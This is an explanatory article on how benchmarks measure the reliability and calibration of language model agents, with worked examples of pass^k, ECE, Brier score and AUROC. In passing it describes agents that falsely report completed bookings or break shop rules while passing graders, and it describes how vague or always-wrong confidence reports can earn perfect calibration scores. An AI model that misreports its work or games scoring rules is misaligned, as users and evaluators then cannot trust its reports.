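# How benchmarks measure the reliability and calibration of language model agents

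## What reliability and calibration mean for a language model agent

A language model agent is a program in which a language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, works through a task in steps, usually with tools such as a search engine or a code runner. People use agents to fix software, look things up and handle customer requests. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. They usually report the share of tasks an agent completed, which does not measure its reliability or calibration. Reliability is how repeatable, robust and predictable an agent's success is. Calibration is how closely an agent's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a well-calibrated agent gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be right.

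### Agents, runs and graders

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions, carries out the tool calls it writes, and passes the results back. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent this way, as does Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The same model in two different scaffolds therefore makes two agents, which can have different scores.

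A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task (some papers call it a trial or a sample). *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as a loop. The agent takes an action, such as a tool call, a question to the user or a stretch of reasoning. The action may change the state of the environment, for instance by adding a row to a bookings database. The environment or the user then returns an observation, and the next action depends on that observation and everything recorded so far. The agent has the full log of the conversation but can access the database only through its tools. The sequence of actions and observations is the run's trajectory.

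Two runs of the same task rarely follow the same trajectory. A language model normally picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from a list of weighted candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Runs differ even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely candidate. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this to rounding in the arithmetic, work split across parallel processors, and the way servers batch requests from different users. Since each step builds on the text before it, one changed word near the start can lead the agent towards a different solution.

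To decide whether a run succeeded, a benchmark needs an answer key (the reference answers or tests) and a grader (the program, person or model that compares the attempt with the key). For programming tasks, the key is often a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the new code works correctly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) preferred unit tests to comparing the code with a reference solution, because many different programs can do the same job. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates customer service, compares the database at the end of the run with the single correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information. Checking the database matters because an agent can say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists.

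A passing grade can be wrong. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent might break the shop's rules by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, yet leave the database exactly as the answer key requires. The grader's mistakes carry over into any reliability figure calculated from its grades.

### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task in a benchmark. Agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the other 20%. If each agent attempts every task once, both score about 80%.

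Few businesses would treat Agents A and B as equals. Agent B fails the same tasks each time, so a business can find those tasks and keep them away from it. Agent A could fail at anything, including a task it completed yesterday. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that accuracy is about the rate of failures and reliability is about their nature.

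Running each task several times exposes the difference. Two measures summarise the results. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed, in both cases averaged over tasks. With five runs:

| | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% | 0.8⁵ = 32.8% |
| Agent B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

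Retrying fixes nearly all of Agent A's failures and none of Agent B's. But when a job requires five successes in a row, Agent A succeeds only a third of the time.

These two agents are the extreme cases. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of agent reliability, states that if the chance of success p varies from case to case around an average R, then pass^k equals the average of p^k, which is at least R^k. Agent A's p does not vary, so its pass^k is exactly R^k. Since p^k is never larger than p, pass^k cannot exceed R, which is the value Agent B reaches. An agent that averages 80% can therefore have a pass^5 anywhere from 33% to 80%.

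Nobody knows an agent's true chance of success on a task, so testers have to estimate it. If n runs of a task produce c successes, the standard estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. Of all the possible groups of k runs from the n, the pass@k formula uses the share that contain only failures, and the pass^k formula uses the share that contain only successes. Chen and colleagues introduced the estimator for pass@k, and Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k and its estimator.

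If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Because only two runs failed, every group of five contains at least one success, and the estimate of pass@5 is 100%.

Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power overestimates, on average, the chance that five runs all succeed. This shortcut gives exactly the right answer for Agent A, 33%, because the observed rate of 0.8 happens to equal the true rate. But ten runs of an agent with a true rate of 80% will sometimes yield seven successes and sometimes ten, and the fifth power raises the estimate for high counts more than it lowers it for low ones. Averaged over all possible counts, weighted by their probability, the shortcut gives about 41%, while the counting formula gives the true value of 33%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in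 *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, attribute the error to counting the same observed run as several fresh ones. The matching shortcut for pass@k gives estimates that are too low on average.

The order of the steps also matters. Milletarì and Kundu compute the estimate for each task and then average over tasks. Pooling all of Agent B's runs first would give a success rate of 80%, and raising that to the fifth power would give a pass^5 of 33%, even though the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task.

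More runs do not replace more tasks. With M tasks and N runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of the average score into two parts:

variance = τ²/M + E[p(1−p)]/(NM)

Here τ² is the variance in the chance of success between tasks, and E[p(1−p)] is the average variance between runs of the same task. These are 0 and 0.16 for Agent A, and 0.16 and 0 for Agent B. On 100 tasks with one run each, both agents' scores have a standard error of 4 percentage points. Ten runs per task reduce Agent A's standard error to 1.3 points but leave Agent B's at 4, because repeating a task that Agent B always passes gives no information about tasks outside the benchmark. The formula also assumes that the benchmark's tasks are drawn at random from a larger pool of work, and extra runs cannot correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

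Whether pass@k or pass^k is the better measure depends on how the agent's output will be used. Chen and colleagues observe that pass@k is equivalent to having an all-knowing judge pick the best of k attempts. A programmer with a good test suite can come close to this by testing each attempt. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work like customer service, where the customer receives only one reply. Bjarnason and colleagues suggest reporting both, with pass@k as an optimistic bound and pass^k as a pessimistic one.

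### Consistency, robustness, calibration and discrimination

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the chance that a system will do its job without failing for a stated length of time in stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, explain why this definition does not yet fit agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance every request an agent will receive, and the software and data around it keep changing. The paper instead measures several kinds of behaviour separately, in a framework of twelve metrics that also covers how much harm failures do.

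Consistency means getting the same result when the same task is run again. If a customer asks an airline's agent five times, under identical conditions, to refund the same order and gets three approvals and two refusals, the agent is inconsistent. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so consistency means little without the success rate.

Robustness means keeping the same success rate when wording, tools or conditions change but the task does not. For example, an agent might book the right flight when asked for one to "NYC on Friday morning", but book the wrong day when asked for one to "New York City on Friday AM". Repeating either request word for word might never reveal the problem, since the agent could give the same result every time.

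Calibration and discrimination both concern confidence. This is often stated confidence, the probability of being right that the model writes out when asked. Confidence is calibrated if, among all the cases with confidence p, a fraction p succeed. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, trace this definition of calibration to Dawid's 1982 work on forecasters.

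Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence scores rank its successes above its failures. If it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster announces a 30% chance every morning, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Lin and colleagues make the same point about any constant prediction. A forecaster who announces 90% before every wet day and 80% before every dry one is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly, and residents could learn to carry an umbrella only on 90% days. Rabanser and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that reviews code, where a team can accept the more confident half of its reviews and send the rest to a person, even if the percentages are off.

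An agent's consistency limits how well anyone can predict its failures before a run. The best possible forecast for Agent A is 80% on every task, which is calibrated but has no discrimination. For Agent B, a perfect forecast would be 100% on some tasks and 0% on the others. After a run, Agent A's failures can be easier to identify because the trajectory may contain clues such as an error message or an empty search result. Confidence figures from before and after a run therefore measure different things and should not be compared directly.

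Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would not need separate measures of reliability and calibration, but they argue that any other agent would. An agent that never fails is consistent by definition, and it can state 100% confidence every time and be calibrated. They are right about less accurate agents, at least those that do a lot of work. If an agent like A succeeded 99% of the time, it would have a 95% chance of getting through five runs without a failure, but only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred. One objection to measuring consistency is that people do not always want it. For example, a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is a poor one. This objection seems right, and it is a reason to look at the separate measures before any combined score.

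### Single questions and other kinds of evidence

A model that answers a single question is the simplest case of an agent. In the terms of Oh and colleagues, the trajectory has one turn and the only available action is to reply. Each run is one answer, so everything above about consistency and confidence still applies, but an early mistake can't spoil later steps. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, stress that confidence in a multi-step agent applies to a whole trajectory of tool calls and intermediate decisions rather than to one answer. They argue that researchers should retest methods built for single answers on trajectories. Good calibration on quiz questions is therefore fairly weak evidence that an agent will be well calibrated over an hour of database work.

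Many tests of agents still consist of questions, mostly because short answers are easy to grade. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) is a typical example. It takes real requests that people posted online and rewrites the open-ended ones as closed questions, with brief answers that do not change over time, so that a simple text comparison can mark them. A question becomes a task for an agent when the agent has to find the answer. *AgentStop* (2026), a paper about ending hopeless runs early to save energy, gives agents web search and questions from two existing sets, SimpleQA and FRAMES, after removing those the model could already answer from memory. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) applies seven older question sets to search agents. Some ask for a single fact, and others contain multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from two or more places. A short answer does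 not show how the agent arrived at it, so a lucky guess earns the same mark as careful research.

No single kind of test covers all of these properties. Questions with an answer key are good for measuring calibration because researchers can easily ask thousands of them, but they involve little or no action. Mathematics problems are good for testing robustness and consistency because a tester can change the names or numbers, work out the new answer exactly, and ask again. Search tasks can show whether confidence still tracks success when the evidence comes from outside the model. In programming tasks, the grader runs the code, so the result depends on what the program does, at least in the cases the tests check. Simulated jobs let researchers restart the same long task from the same state or break a tool on purpose, but the setting is invented. Audits of benchmarks can show how much apparent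 overconfidence comes from faulty answer keys, since an agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Observing real work covers the tasks that people actually give agents, but those tasks seldom have an answer key and are almost never run twice.

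## Formulas that score confidence, with a worked example

To score an agent's confidence, a tester needs the confidence c that the agent gave for each answer and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose an agent answers ten questions and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
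|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | +30 points |
| 60% | 3 | 2 | 67% | −7 points |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 0% | +20 points |

The agent got half the questions right, with a mean confidence of 67%.

### Calibration: the overconfidence gap, ECE and RMS error

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, here 0.67 − 0.50 = +0.17. It is the only measure in this section whose sign shows whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident. However, opposite errors cancel, so an agent that gave 100% confidence to five wrong answers and 0% to five right ones would have a gap of zero.

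The expected calibration error (ECE) prevents most of this cancelling by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and measuring the gap in each bin separately:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc_b is the share of that bin's answers that are right, and conf_b is their mean confidence. With one bin for each confidence level, the ten answers give 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.21.

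*Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) introduced ECE under that name and used ten bins. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applied it to image and text classifiers with 15 bins of equal width, which became the usual choice. The 2017 paper also included reliability diagrams, which plot the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's confidence, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

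RMS calibration error squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root:

RMS error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (acc_b − conf_b)² )

For the ten answers, this is √0.0543 = 0.233. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard expert questions, has models give a confidence from 0% to 100% and reports this version.

On the same bins, the absolute overconfidence gap (0.17 here) is never larger than the ECE (0.21), and the ECE is never larger than the RMS error (0.233). Two papers could therefore report a "calibration error" of 21% and 23% for the same answers, if one used the ECE and the other the RMS error.

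### Discrimination: AUROC and the risk–coverage curve

AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. By convention, a tie counts as half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 13 of them, the same in 8 and lower in 4, so the AUROC is (13 + 8/2)/25 = 0.68.

If ties count as losses, the score falls to 13/25 = 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Rabanser and colleagues' formula counts only pairs where the success has strictly higher confidence than the failure, although they describe it as equivalent to the ordinary AUROC. The two are equal only when no success ties with a failure. Ties are common when a model states its confidence in round numbers, so the rule for ties can change a score by more than the difference between two models.

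The risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as a user drops low-confidence answers. Coverage is the share of answers kept, and risk is the share of kept answers that are wrong.

| Answers kept | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 50% |
| Confidence of 60% or more | 80% | 37.5% |
| Confidence of 90% | 50% | 40% |

Dropping the answers given with 20% confidence makes the remaining answers much more accurate. Dropping the 60% answers as well lowers accuracy slightly, because they were right more often than the 90% answers, though with so few answers this could easily be luck. AUROC would not show where the useful cut-off is. Lin and colleagues note that researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which also hides the cut-off.

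### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and it needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

The ten squared differences add up to 2.41, so the score is 0.241. The two wrong answers at 90% account for 1.62 of that total.

An agent gets its best expected Brier score by reporting its true probability of being right. If that probability is p and the agent reports c, the expected score is

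p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on c, and (c − p)² is zero only when c = p.

*Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) calls a score strictly proper if an agent minimizes its expected penalty only by reporting its true chance of being right. Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. One is the absolute difference |c − y|, where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 if the agent is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.7 − 0.4c, which is lowest when it claims 100% confidence.

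This proof assumes a fixed answer, but a model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that a model has a calibration error of zero if it is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence. Such a model also has a Brier score of zero, the best possible. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, find a related flaw in calibration errors computed from a model's top answer, and they fix it by adding a small penalty for wrong answers. Without such a penalty, a confidence score needs to be reported together with accuracy.

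### An agent that always says 50%

Now take a second agent that also gets five of the ten questions right but reports 50% confidence every time.

| | First agent | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | +0.17 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.21 | 0 |
| RMS error | 0.233 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.241 | 0.25 |
| AUROC, ties as half | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| AUROC, ties as losses | 0.52 | 0 |

The second agent always reports the same confidence, like the forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. It scores zero on all three calibration measures, so none of them penalises this. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) prove in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that RMS error is zero when a model always reports its own overall accuracy, because all its answers fall into one bin where confidence and accuracy are equal.

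Calibration depends on the questions as well as the model. Suppose the second agent is right on 90% of history questions and 10% of chemistry questions. Its 50% confidence matches its accuracy on an equal mix of the two, but is 40 points too low for history and 40 points too high for chemistry. Good calibration on a benchmark is therefore limited evidence that a model is calibrated on any one kind of work.

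The Brier score does separate the two agents, but only by 0.009. Splitting it into three parts, a method Lin and colleagues trace to Murphy (1973), shows why:

Brier = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

- Miscalibration is Σ (n_b / N) × (conf_b − acc_b)², the square of the RMS error.
- Discrimination is Σ (n_b / N) × (acc_b − acc)², where acc is the overall accuracy. It is large when some bins have much higher accuracy than others.
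- Uncertainty is acc × (1 − acc), which depends only on how often the agent is right.

For the first agent this gives 0.054 − 0.063 + 0.25 = 0.241. For the second it gives 0 − 0 + 0.25. The first agent's confidence does contain information, mostly in the 20% answers, which contribute 0.05 of the 0.063. But its miscalibration cancels nearly all of the benefit. (The split is exact here because all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. With a spread of values inside each bin it is only approximate.)

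The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare between agents of different accuracy. An agent that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% has a Brier score of 0.0475, even though it has no discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues use one minus the Brier score as their overall measure of how predictable an agent is, because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. On that scale the first agent scores 0.759, the always-50% agent 0.75 and the always-95% agent 0.95. This measure depends on accuracy, although they want their metrics to be independent of it. It would be fairer to compare each agent's Brier score with acc × (1 − acc), the score it would get by always reporting its own accuracy.

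### How the bins change the result

ECE depends on bins that the tester chooses. The same ten answers give several different values:

| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| One bin for everything | 0.17 |
| Two bins, split at 50% confidence | 0.17 |
| One bin per confidence level | 0.21 |
| One bin per answer | 0.39 |

ECE equals the size of the overconfidence gap when all answers fall in a single bin. If each bin holds only one answer, its accuracy is either 0% or 100%, so even a well-calibrated confidence of 60% counts as an error of 40 or 60 percentage points.

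Bins that are too wide hide errors. Suppose half the answers in a bin have 82% confidence and are all right, while the other half have 98% confidence and are right 80% of the time. Each half is off by 18 points, but in opposite directions, so the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 90%. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, the binned error is never higher than the true calibration error. For an image classifier they had already recalibrated, the measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

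Small samples push ECE the other way. If a calibrated agent answers ten questions at 50% confidence, it will often get four or six right, and sometimes three or seven. ECE counts deviations in either direction as error, so they don't cancel out over repeated tests. The average ECE is 0.12 with ten answers in the bin, 0.04 with 100 and 0.013 with 1,000, even though the true error is zero.

Spreading answers over more bins increases the sampling error again. According to Lu and colleagues, this error grows as √(m/n) for n answers in m bins, so 100 answers in ten bins are roughly as noisy as ten answers in one. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times with 200 answers and 15 equal-width bins, and the measured ECE was consistently large. They found that ECE's bias is worst for perfectly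 calibrated models, so as models become better calibrated, more of their measured error is noise.

One response is to put the same number of answers in each bin, which Roelofs and colleagues found less biased than using bins of equal width. The RMS code behind *Humanity's Last Exam* does this. Its setting β is the number of answers per bin, though it is easy to mistake for the number of bins. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, put 100 predictions in each bin. *AssertBench* (2025), which tests whether models stand by true statements, used 50. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which asks models to prove research-level results in theoretical computer science, used 40 for its set of 398 problems. With 40 answers per bin and accuracy near 50%, chance alone produces an RMS error of about 8 points.

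When many answers share a confidence value, a boundary between equal-count bins can fall in the middle of them. If it splits a run of answers with 90% confidence, for example, the result depends on how the program happened to order them. Dimitriadis and colleagues identify this as a common cause of unstable results. They also show that reliability diagrams for 92 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, looked drastically different with nine, ten and eleven equal-width bins.

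The number of bins can reverse a ranking. When Lu and colleagues compared versions of an image classifier using 5 bins and then 2,000, the relationship between calibration error and prediction quality changed direction.

Kumar and colleagues adopt one of several proposed corrections. It comes from weather forecasting, and it estimates how much of each bin's squared gap is due to chance and subtracts that amount. The standard estimate for a bin is acc_b(1 − acc_b)/(n_b − 1). For the first agent, the weighted total of these estimates is 0.063, which is more than the measured squared error of 0.054. (The total equals the agent's discrimination term only by coincidence.) Ten answers are therefore not enough to show that the first agent is miscalibrated, even though its ECE is 0.21.

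Roelofs and colleagues also propose adding bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. The best number of bins grows with the sample size. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derive the number that minimises their bound on the bias.

Correcting for noise still leaves an incentive to be vague. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events with true probabilities spread between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports each probability exactly never repeats a figure, so every forecast gets its own bin and ECE is at least 1/3, while one who always says 50% has an ECE close to zero. Fixed bins reduce this advantage but don't eliminate it.

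Their alternative splits the answers into two bins at a random confidence level, adds up the signed errors (c − y) in each bin, squares the two totals, and averages over all possible splits. Honest probabilities then have the lowest expected error. This guarantee applies to answers scored as a batch. A forecaster that learns each outcome before making the next forecast can use later, easier questions to offset earlier bad luck. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no sound calibration measure can fully prevent this.

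### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence after the model produces it, using a separate set of answers already known to be right or wrong. If answers with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time in that set, the simplest fix is to replace 90% with 60%.

Temperature scaling is a milder way to correct confidence. A classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one number, T, before the conversion. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and the tester picks the T that best fits the separate set. When Guo and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a 110-layer image classifier, the classifier's ECE fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. Its accuracy stayed the same, because dividing all the scores by T leaves the highest score highest.

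The equivalent for a single stated confidence is to divide the logarithm of its odds by T. With T = 2, this takes the square root of the odds. The first agent's 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), its 60% becomes 55%, and its 20% becomes 33%. ECE falls only from 0.21 to 0.18, because the 20% answers were all wrong and their confidence rose. AUROC stays at 0.68 because the order of the answers by confidence has not changed.

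Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each confidence level with the share of answers at that level that were right, and merges neighbouring levels whenever the higher one has a smaller share right. The first agent got a smaller share right at 90% than at 60%, so the method merges those answers into one group of eight with five right. The new confidence levels are 0% and 62.5%. ECE on these ten answers falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.188, although both would probably be worse on new questions. The merge also turns some wrongly ordered pairs into ties, which raises AUROC, but only to 0.70.

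Recalibration methods that keep the answers in the same order can't create discrimination, but methods that can reorder them sometimes appear to. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues built an artificial data set on which a simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.50. Platt scaling, a two-parameter method, left it at 0.50, isotonic regression raised it to 0.65, and replacing each score with the observed frequency of positive cases in its bin raised it to 0.84. The original scores contained information, but higher scores did not consistently mean a higher chance of a positive case. A language model whose 60% answers are right more often than its 90% answers has a mild form of the same problem.

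Recalibration can't separate two answers that have the same confidence unless it uses other information. The always-50% agent is already calibrated, so recalibrating it would change nothing. Matta and colleagues asked a Qwen reasoning model 1,500 short factual questions, and its stated confidence had an RMS error of 0.778 and an AUROC of 0.559, close to the always-50% agent's 0.5. Recalibration could remove most of the RMS error, but the adjusted confidence would still give a user little help in finding the wrong answers.

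The choice of calibration measure also affects which recalibration method a tester picks. Across ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues picked the best method three times using ordinary ECE and seven times using their own measure.

### Which measures to report together

Testers should report accuracy and the number of answers with every confidence score. With ECE or RMS error, they should also report the rule used to form the bins and the signed overconfidence gap, which *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) recommends including. They should also state how they calculated confidence, because the method can change the score even when the model stays the same. In that paper's tests of small language models, rescaling the probabilities of the valid answer letters to add up to one changed ECE by 0.149 on average.

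A report should state how its AUROC treats ties and compare the Brier score with that of a constant forecast at the same accuracy. If people will use the confidence to decide which answers to check, the risk–coverage curve is probably the most useful measure, because it shows the error rate at each cut-off. A short report on the first agent could read: ten answers, 50% right; overconfidence gap +0.17; ECE 0.21 with one bin per confidence level; Brier score 0.241, against 0.25 for a constant forecast; AUROC 0.68, counting ties as half; error rate 37.5% after dropping the least confident fifth of answers.

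## Ways to obtain a confidence figure from a model

The formulas above require a confidence c, which a tester has to obtain from the model. The four main ways of doing so can give very different figures for the same answer.

| Method | What the tester needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's text | A few words, or one short call |
| Token probabilities | The probabilities behind the text | Almost none |
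| The model's true-or-false verdict on its answer | The probabilities behind the text | One call with a one-word reply |
| Agreement among K samples | The model's text and a way to match answers | K − 1 more full answers |

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. After each answer, Matta and colleagues ask the same model, in a separate message, for the probability that its guess is right, as a bare number between 0 and 1. Other testers request the answer and the probability together, or convert hedges such as "probably" into numbers, as in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). Testers can ask an agent before, during or after the run.

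The results vary widely. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to two models and measured AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. These are close to a perfect ranking, though the models made only nine and eight errors. The Qwen model that Matta and colleagues tested scored 0.559.

Small models can be very overconfident on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee audited 15 open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, with five versions of the prompt for each. Their main claims rest on five or ten of these models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each, five models were right 16% to 29% of the time, but their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher. On the four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probabilities.

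Sometimes the model gives no usable number. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B produced a readable confidence figure for only 0.2% of its answers on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, though with most other wordings it nearly always produced one. Karmakar and Chatterjee exclude unreadable replies from their calibration scores, as do Matta and colleagues. A score calculated this way can describe a small and unusual part of a model's output, and readers can't tell whether it does unless the tester also reports how many replies were readable.

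Stated confidence also depends little on whether the answer is correct. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave models ready-made answers and asked only for the probability that each was correct. Correct answers received, on average, only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of pairs the wrong answer received more. On trivia questions, replacing an accepted alternative name for the right answer with the standard name raised confidence by 0.114. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models state higher confidence in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it attributes the same answer to the user.

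### Token probabilities

Token confidence uses the probability a model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can take the probability of the letter the model chose. For longer answers, Kim and Kang take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that length alone does not lower the score. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and their geometric mean is 0.71.

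Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write particular words, not how likely its answer is to be true. "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" are the same answer, but the probability is split between the two wordings. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of its first token is also a poor guide to its final choice.

Even when the answers are single letters, the tester has to decide whether to rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model puts 30% of its probability on B, 10% on the other letters and 60% on words such as "The". Its confidence in B is 0.30 before rescaling and 0.75 after. In the most extreme case in Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, this choice changed Mistral-7B's ECE on SST-2 from 0.891 to 0.066. The average change was 0.149, but part of that came from a separate flaw in the audit, which used one rule to identify the model's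 chosen letter and another to mark it. With a single rule, the average was 0.114.

The text before the answer matters even more. Kim and Kang measured the token probability of the same answer after the bare question and after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. They tested all 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets.

| | After the bare question | After the original prompt |
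|---|---|---|
| Mean token confidence | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| Mean ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| Mean AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 |

The two versions of token confidence have almost the same ECE, but their errors run in opposite directions. Token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. Stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.702, which placed it between the two versions at ranking answers. In 8 of the 20 combinations, switching versions clearly changed whether stated or token confidence ranked answers better. Most of the difference between the versions came from the instruction in the prompt. Kim and Kang recommend using the original prompt when a model scores its own answers, which seems right, since the score would be used under those conditions.

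### The model's verdict on its own answer

A tester can also show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probabilities of the two replies. This method usually goes by the name P(True). Matta and colleagues calculate

confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, dividing the first by their sum gives a confidence of 0.75. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) instead uses the raw probability of the reply that means "true", which would be 0.6 here and would still need rescaling.

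P(True) avoids the problem of probability being split among different wordings of the same answer, because the model evaluates an answer that is already written. However, the misconception that produced a wrong answer can also lead the model to rate it as true.

Whether P(True) beats token probabilities depends on the model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested both on school science questions. Switching from token probabilities to P(True) lowered the ECE of Microsoft's small Phi-2 model from 0.134 to 0.064 but raised that of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.119 to 0.272. For a larger Qwen model, it raised ECE from 0.166 to 0.252 but slightly improved the Brier score, from 0.268 to 0.253.

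### Agreement among repeated samples

The fourth method is to ask the same question K times, group the matching answers, and use the share in the largest group as the confidence. If eight of ten answers are "42", the confidence is 80%.

Numbers and option letters are easy to match, but free text is not. Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital ten times:

| Answer | Times |
|---|---|
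| Sydney | 4 |
| Canberra | 3 |
| It is Canberra | 2 |
| Canberra, Australia | 1 |

Matching exact text makes "Sydney" the winner with 40%. Grouping by meaning makes Canberra the winner with 60%. Semantic entropy, a measure from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), describes how widely the answers spread over such groups. In its simplest form it is

H = −Σ p_g ln p_g

where p_g is the share of answers in group g. It is zero when every answer means the same thing. Here it is 0.67, against 1.28 for exact text. Entropy is not a probability, so a tester can use it to rank answers but needs labelled examples to turn it into a percentage.

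Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group if a classifier finds that each implies the other. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o for this instead. Mistakenly merging different answers inflates agreement and therefore confidence, while splitting equivalent ones lowers both.

Repeated sampling makes a wrong answer look certain if the model gives it consistently. Suppose a single sample has a 35% chance of being the right answer and a 55% chance of being one particular wrong answer. With enough samples, the most common answer will almost certainly be the wrong one. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proves that more samples help only if the right answer is more likely than every individual wrong one.

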